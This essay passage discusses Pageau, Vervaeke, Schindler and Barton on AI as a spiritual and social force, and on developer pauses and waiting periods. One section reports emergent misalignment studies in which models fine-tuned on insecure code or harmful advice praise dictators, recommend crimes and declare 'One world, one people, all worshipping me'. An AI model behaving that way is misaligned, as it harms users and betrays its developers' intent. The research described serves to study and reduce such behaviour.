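The comparison with tossing objects is weak because a handful of bones contains no record of what people have thought. Correcting it strengthens Pageau's point about inheritance, since old patterns can enter the model from text before anyone has rated an answer. Olah (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, similarly says that models grow on "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech". Pageau's other comparison, with gematria, is closer because gematria also uses calculation to find connections in things people have already written.

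### Characters nobody asked for

Researchers have since studied something close to what Pageau feared, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts behaving badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues that began this work. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it started praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

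In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the bad character. They trained copies of four downloadable models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 examples per subject. On eight open-ended questions, these copies gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on good advice.

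Vetter and colleagues then broke the models' internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. Training on bad advice had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests that a chatbot act evil, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. When they strengthened a single feature in a model without the harmful training, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned. Strengthening another feature, in a different model, produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

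They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination, which closely resembles Pageau's theory. But models trained on those human-written documents did not reliably become misaligned. They did when trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content. So the stories alone were not enough, and the question-and-answer form or the machine's phrasing made a difference. The documents were a stand-in for the models' real training data, which the developers have not disclosed.

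Nadaf examined the internal activity of a single model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout the harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

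This is good evidence that training can draw on a character already present in the model. It doesn't show where the character came from, because developers had already trained this model to follow instructions. Blocking the pattern was an imperfect fix, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. In Nadaf's own runs with insecure code, the version presented as teaching material produced at least as much misalignment as the version without that framing, so the runs did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found.

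Pageau was right that developers can call up a broad character they never intended, but neither study supports his claim that such characters are ancient or have purposes of their own. The strongest feature that Vetter and colleagues found responds to people trying to put a chatbot into an "evil" mode, which is a recent practice rather than a 100,000-year-old one. The team also reduced misaligned answers, to about 1% in one model, by turning harmful features down. Strengthening some of the weakened safety features worked about as well. These results fit Vervaeke's reply about remedies, although a model that habitually refuses harmful requests is still far from being like the Buddha.

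Both studies looked for villainous behaviour, which is as easy to recognise as Bing's outbursts, but neither tested for scapegoating. Researchers could test for it by giving a model many accounts of a failed project, changing only which employee is the newcomer, and checking whether the model tends to blame whoever is the newcomer.

### From the beast to the Grail

In the 2022 conversation with Keller, Pageau contrasted the speaking image with another image from Revelation, the heavenly Jerusalem, which comes down from heaven with a garden at its centre. The city gathers in the glory of the nations, so what people make serves what is natural. He thought the outcome would depend on what people give their highest attention to, and he feared they had come to worship their own desires. The use of technology during Covid, especially in Canada, had made him much more worried, but he still expected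 a happy ending, perhaps after a trip through hell.

In June 2023 Pageau talked with Jordan Hall about what it would mean to build a god, and he later reposted the conversation in *Artificial Intelligence in Biblical Terms* (Pageau, 2023). The clip *I Hope People Are Confused When They Say This* appears to come from it. In the clip, Pageau objects to calling something a god merely because it is powerful. He says a god in the ancient sense is more like a king, or like war, which takes hold of people so firmly that it is ridiculous to suggest they all just stop fighting. A genie has power but waits for someone else's wish. A person who wishes for money gets it, along with side effects they never considered. Pageau hoped that technologists who spoke of building a god really meant a genie, because the thought of their building a ruler frightened him "beyond belief".

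By the 2024 panel, Pageau feared that people were summoning gods without knowing it. The divination argument explains how a machine that waits for wishes could also be such a god, since it may have learned a ruling pattern from language. He mentioned the tradition around the Book of Enoch, in which dealings between human beings and higher powers bring technical knowledge and the end of an age. Vervaeke answered with the example of Noah, who also builds something but has the right relationship to God, and Pageau agreed completely.

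Pageau also suggested that people want to build AI partly because they have lost their wisdom traditions, like the sorcerer's apprentice who sets the brooms to work without knowing why or when to do it. Vervaeke agreed with this too. On this view, AI is both a product of the meaning crisis and a likely cause of more of it. The apprentice came up again when Pageau discussed AI with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist on The Symbolic World in December 2025.

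In 2026 Pageau concentrated on what AI is for. On 9 May he gave a lecture on whom AI serves at a Ralston College symposium in Savannah, Georgia, where McGilchrist and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram also spoke (Ralston College, *AI and the Battle for the Soul*, 2026). According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Jonathan Pageau* (2026), he used four old stories to discuss the purposes of technological power and the sacrifices it requires. Prometheus steals fire from the gods for humans, and the builders of Babel raise a tower towards heaven to make a name for themselves. Worshippers sacrifice children to Moloch. In the Grail legend, a knight sees the Grail but fails to ask whom it serves, and a wounded king goes unhealed.

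The works he mentioned included Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which uses the god's name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value to keep up. Mammon had stood for the greed behind AI, and the image of Moloch puts more emphasis on what people give up.

Pageau had asked a version of the Grail question on the panel. He said that people who meet to play basketball know what has brought them together, but AI's builders are assembling the most powerful body ever with no idea what purpose it will take on. Vervaeke answered that a computer is meant to help with any problem, and that nobody built civilisation to solve one particular problem either. This is a fair point about how useful things can begin, but it leaves open who will benefit from them, and many civilisations have served their kings much better than their farmers.

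Pageau spoke about the Grail at the ARC conference in June 2026. According to a summary of *You’ll stop using ChatGPT after listening to this* (Pageau, 2026), he criticised technology leaders who warn about dangers while building the thing they warn about, and societies that give up jobs and mental health to stay ahead of rivals such as China. His answer was largely for individuals to ask whom they serve and to look after their memory, skills, relationships and spiritual life. This may well protect the people who do it, but it is less clear how it would stop a race that, on Pageau's own account, no individual controls.

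## Where they disagree: made minds, idols and whether AI can be steered

Pageau and Vervaeke agree that some kind of agency is at work in AI and that people should not worship it. They disagree about whether a machine could ever have a mind of its own. Pageau thinks it could not. If he is right, nobody can raise a machine to be wise, and who owns the machines matters much more than how they are raised.

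### Begotten or made

On the 2024 panel, Pageau said he did not see how people could make something that did not derive from their own consciousness. He concluded that an AI system could only increase certain people's power or live as a parasite on human minds. He also rejected Vervaeke's comparison of machines to children because children, unlike machines, come out of their parents' nature.

Vervaeke replied that people make their children too, first biologically and then by bringing them up in a culture. He is right that upbringing is a kind of making, but the difference Pageau has in mind remains, because a newborn is hungry before anyone has taught it anything.

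Schindler gave the objection a more philosophical form. The Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of Christian belief, calls the Son of God "begotten, not made", and Schindler applied this distinction to living things in general. A watchmaker assembles gears that existed before the watch and would still be gears without it, whereas a chick begins as one living cell, and its heart and wings grow as parts of it. Living things pass on a unity they already have. Schindler thinks intelligence depends on this unity and is therefore a way of being before it is a way of acting. He worries that researchers who look for intelligent behaviour have replaced intelligence with its function. Following the philosopher Robert Spaemann, he holds that if people define a thing by what it achieves, they can always substitute something else that achieves the same.

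The creed uses the phrase to set the Son apart from creatures. But in Christian teaching human beings are also creatures, made by God, and they have minds, so the creed alone does little to settle whether a made thing can have a mind. The objection must be that human makers cannot give what God gives. Pageau seems to hold this view. He said that even a car gets its unity from a purpose its builders had before they collected the parts, and that such purposes come from heaven. He thinks people building AI are collecting parts in the hope that a unity will appear.

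Vervaeke's comparison with aeroplanes answers part of this. He pointed out that aeroplanes really fly, and that their flight is not parasitic on ours, since we cannot fly. So an artificial thing can have a real ability without borrowing it from its makers. But Schindler replied that flying is an activity, and asked whether anyone could make a bird, including what it is like to be one. Vervaeke accepted that a tool differs from an agent. His comparison works only if thinking resembles flying, which Schindler denies.

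Vervaeke points out that language models organise themselves during training, which weakens the idea that a maker assembles them from parts. But this self-organisation does not give a model the unity Schindler is talking about, and Vervaeke says current models are nowhere near autopoiesis.

Schindler then asked whether a machine could beget another machine. Aristotle thought that growth and reproduction were one power, because a bird eats to maintain itself and breeds to maintain the form of a bird. Vervaeke suspected "crypto vitalism", a hidden belief that life contains some secret ingredient. He asked how anyone could separate consciousness from function when consciousness causes behaviour and is changed by it. Schindler denied believing in a secret ingredient, since he did not regard form as a special kind of matter.

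That answers the charge of vitalism, but not the question about function. If an organism's unity changes what the organism does, researchers can look for the effect and try to reproduce it. Otherwise, nobody could tell a machine with that unity from one without it. Schindler may be right that people might have to grasp the unity by insight because they cannot fully put it into words, but an engineer could not test that.

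In his last reply, Vervaeke said a human body is itself a society of billions of living things, and cited the biologist Michael Levin for evidence that organisms and societies may not differ in kind. He added that science can now explain how a whole constrains its parts. Schindler answered that a constraint acts on something already there, while the unity he means has to come first. He could imagine engineers deriving that unity from a living thing, by some electronic version of cloning, and found the idea frightening.

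Levin's work does not fully answer this objection, because the cells that cooperate in a body are already alive and came from other living cells. The origin of life would be a better example for Vervaeke. If chemistry produced the first cell, then a living unity once arose from parts that were not alive. Schindler and Pageau could still say that God gave the cell its unity, and that no human engineer was involved.

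Vervaeke was willing to leave the rest as "a clash of intuitions". He also conceded that the attempt to build minds might fail and that the failure might reveal something unique in people, a concession Schindler found especially illuminating. But a failure could also come from bad design or a lack of money, and a success might not persuade Schindler, who could call it merely intelligent behaviour.

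### Would anyone buy a sage?

Pageau also doubted that a wise machine would look anything like today's AI. He said most people cannot see the wise at all, citing Christ's images of the seed and the pearl, and an Orthodox tradition that unknown people hold up the world by their prayers. When a wise person becomes too visible, he said, others get annoyed and want to kill them. He thought silicon sages were very unlikely because AI exists because of money and has enormous reach.

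Vervaeke thought Pageau was picturing a machine that became more intelligent without becoming more caring. In Vervaeke's theory, a rational agent has to care about the truth, so care must grow with rationality. He argued that anyone who expects machines to become much better than people at solving problems should admit they could also become much more caring and humble. He said Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha adapted to whoever they were talking to, and he imagined a machine with far more of that ability. He also compared the sages to students of his who surpass him and then come back to help.

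This shows that silicon sages are possible if Vervaeke's theory is right, but it doesn't make them likely. By his account, rationality only partly follows from intelligence, so a machine could become much cleverer and only a little more rational. He admitted that developers might stop there. Socrates and Jesus are also awkward examples for him, because both became very visible and the authorities killed them, as Pageau would expect.

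Pageau's remark about annoyance applies even better to a product. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at midnight to help her write a furious message to her brother. A wise friend would tell her to go to bed. If the chatbot does the same, she can use another app to write the message, and the first company may lose a subscriber. Companies will sell sages only if enough customers want to be contradicted, or if someone other than the customer pays.

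Schindler was more worried about habit than worship. He said people usually discuss alignment as if only the machines would change, but he expected people to align themselves to the machines. When a drug relieves part of a psychological disorder, he said, people start to reinterpret the mind to suit the drug. He imagined AI designing homes, bus routes and restaurant menus and writing music, and asked whether people who lived with the results would become heartless too. This does not require anyone to think a machine is a god, nor does it depend on Vervaeke's later thresholds, because people can adapt to the models they already have.

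### Ryan Barton's more hopeful theology

Barton, who runs a technology company and Vervaeke's foundation, had given the essay a very different Christian response in May 2023. He wanted Christians to stop using Revelation to predict what AI would do because, he said, they had been trying to predict the future with it for 2,000 years and had never succeeded. At 18 and 19 he had belonged to a community whose leader expected Christ to return in five to 50 years, probably closer to five. He had since seen what happened to members who put off starting a career.

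This criticism only partly applies to Pageau, who looks for patterns in Revelation and does not try to date the end of the world. But Barton's other criticism, that calling AI a fallen spirit could stop Christians from imagining anything better, does apply to Pageau.

Barton took his own model from C.S. Lewis's Space Trilogy, in which intelligent beings on other planets have fallen less far than humans, or not at all. He suggested that people might limit how far machines fall by shaping them to desire what is good, and trust God with any redemption they still needed. He thought Christianity could contribute *agape*, or self-giving love, and spoke of "loving up" the machines as parents do their children. Vervaeke, who draws heavily on the Neoplatonists, agreed that this idea fit best within Christianity.

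Vervaeke asked Barton what Christians should do if a silicon sage turned out to be as profound as Jesus. Barton said they should rejoice. Vervaeke then suggested that they could still keep Jesus as Lord, because Jesus was human and could show humans how to transcend themselves in a way no machine could. Barton accepted this but did not want to limit Jesus to that role. Vervaeke admitted that his essay had been a little too harsh about Christianity and treated the conversation as an amendment to the essay.

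He also warned Barton that if believers insist machines can never be intelligent as people are, and machines then do everything people can do better than people do it, their religion will start to look ridiculous. This warning bears on Pageau and Schindler too. It has less force against Schindler, because his argument is about what a machine is and no performance can refute it. He would still have to explain why this matters to a patient whose machine doctor diagnoses better than a human one.

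Barton was wary of the companies and said it would take an act of God for people to align AI with the good instead of with Moloch.

### Is anybody listening?

Pageau told the panel that warnings and calls to slow down were not reaching anybody, because the economic pressure was too strong. Vervaeke thought this unfair. He said that people helping to build the machines inside the companies were listening to him and trying to involve their colleagues, though he could not name them. He put the chance that this would make a difference below 70% but well above zero, and called his attitude "rational hope". He also expected costly failures to make companies want machines that correct themselves. He took comfort from his view that intelligence must eventually run into diminishing returns, but admitted that nobody knows where the limit is, which matters because a limit far above human ability would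 offer little comfort.

When the discussion turned to someone using the models to summon a god of war, Vervaeke said nuclear weapons were so monstrous that rival states had built constraints around them out of self-interest. Schindler replied that the same states had kept improving the weapons, and wondered whether anyone had ever decided they were powerful enough. Vervaeke mentioned SALT, the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, but granted that governments had found ways around the limits.

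The SALT agreements mostly capped missile launchers, and the big cuts in warheads came with later treaties. So Vervaeke was right that rivals can restrain themselves, but it took decades. AI is probably harder to restrain in one respect, because a company can make money every time somebody uses its model, while a missile in its silo earns nothing.

Events in 2026 gave both men better evidence. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the pace at which they improve their models. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

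In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

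So warnings now reach some people. Amodei's account of how companies change also resembles Vervaeke's hope about insiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

But Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, so there is no reason to credit Vervaeke's essay. The delay doesn't support Vervaeke's prediction about costly failures either, since Anthropic says it acted without one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. This would fit the prediction better, but the commenter gave no source. Another asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have paused anyway.

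Even if the pause is genuine, it may not change much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of the pause. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

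Waiting periods do more because they slow the research itself. Amodei wants to start with a required wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker.

| Measure | Estimate by | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
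| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates do not independently confirm each other. Lifland also says the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait are very uncertain. But Amodei had written in September about what "an extra year or two" could do for safety, and on these estimates none of the measures would add close to that much time.

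This supports Pageau's argument. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Rivals can also use this argument, as they can Musk's case for building Grok. Amodei grants that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and Lotz notes that Amodei's company went public less than two weeks before he published the November essay.

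Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. That would be much closer to arms control than anything companies have done alone. Governments might be able to control the race together, even if Pageau is right that no individual can. Schindler's objection about nuclear weapons would then matter in practice, because a treaty could restrict how people use the models while letting the models keep improving.

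### Programmes and purposes

Vervaeke's mentoring proposal gives people something to do even before anyone builds a machine that cares. Pageau asks what purpose AI serves, and his practical advice is mostly for individuals, but he offers no comparable programme.

Schindler illustrated the question about purpose with a story from the media critic Neil Postman, who once asked a car salesman what problem electric windows solved. They saved him from winding the window down, which Postman had never considered a problem. Amodei has a better answer when the same question is asked about AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

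Few people would object to that purpose, and it shows that at least one of AI's builders has something definite in mind. But the same models also serve customers and investors who want other things, so Pageau's question is most useful when people ask it about one decision at a time. For example, better security for a model's weights protects the public from misuse by thieves, and it also protects the company's property. The question would also help with mentoring, because Vervaeke explains how to raise a machine but says much less about who should choose its mentors. If a company pays them, the machine may learn the company's idea of what is good.

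There is little sign that either man has persuaded the other since the panel. Their June 2025 conversation, *What Is Spirit?*, reached AI only after an hour and a half spent discussing whether spirits exist outside people's minds, a question close to their disagreement about where a machine's purpose could come from. Pageau called it one of his most meaningful conversations with Vervaeke and mentioned "powerful personal transformations" that Vervaeke had shared, but he did not report a change of mind about AI. Earlier that year, Vervaeke had partly retreated from his position on whether language models are general, but that was not one of his disputes with Pageau.
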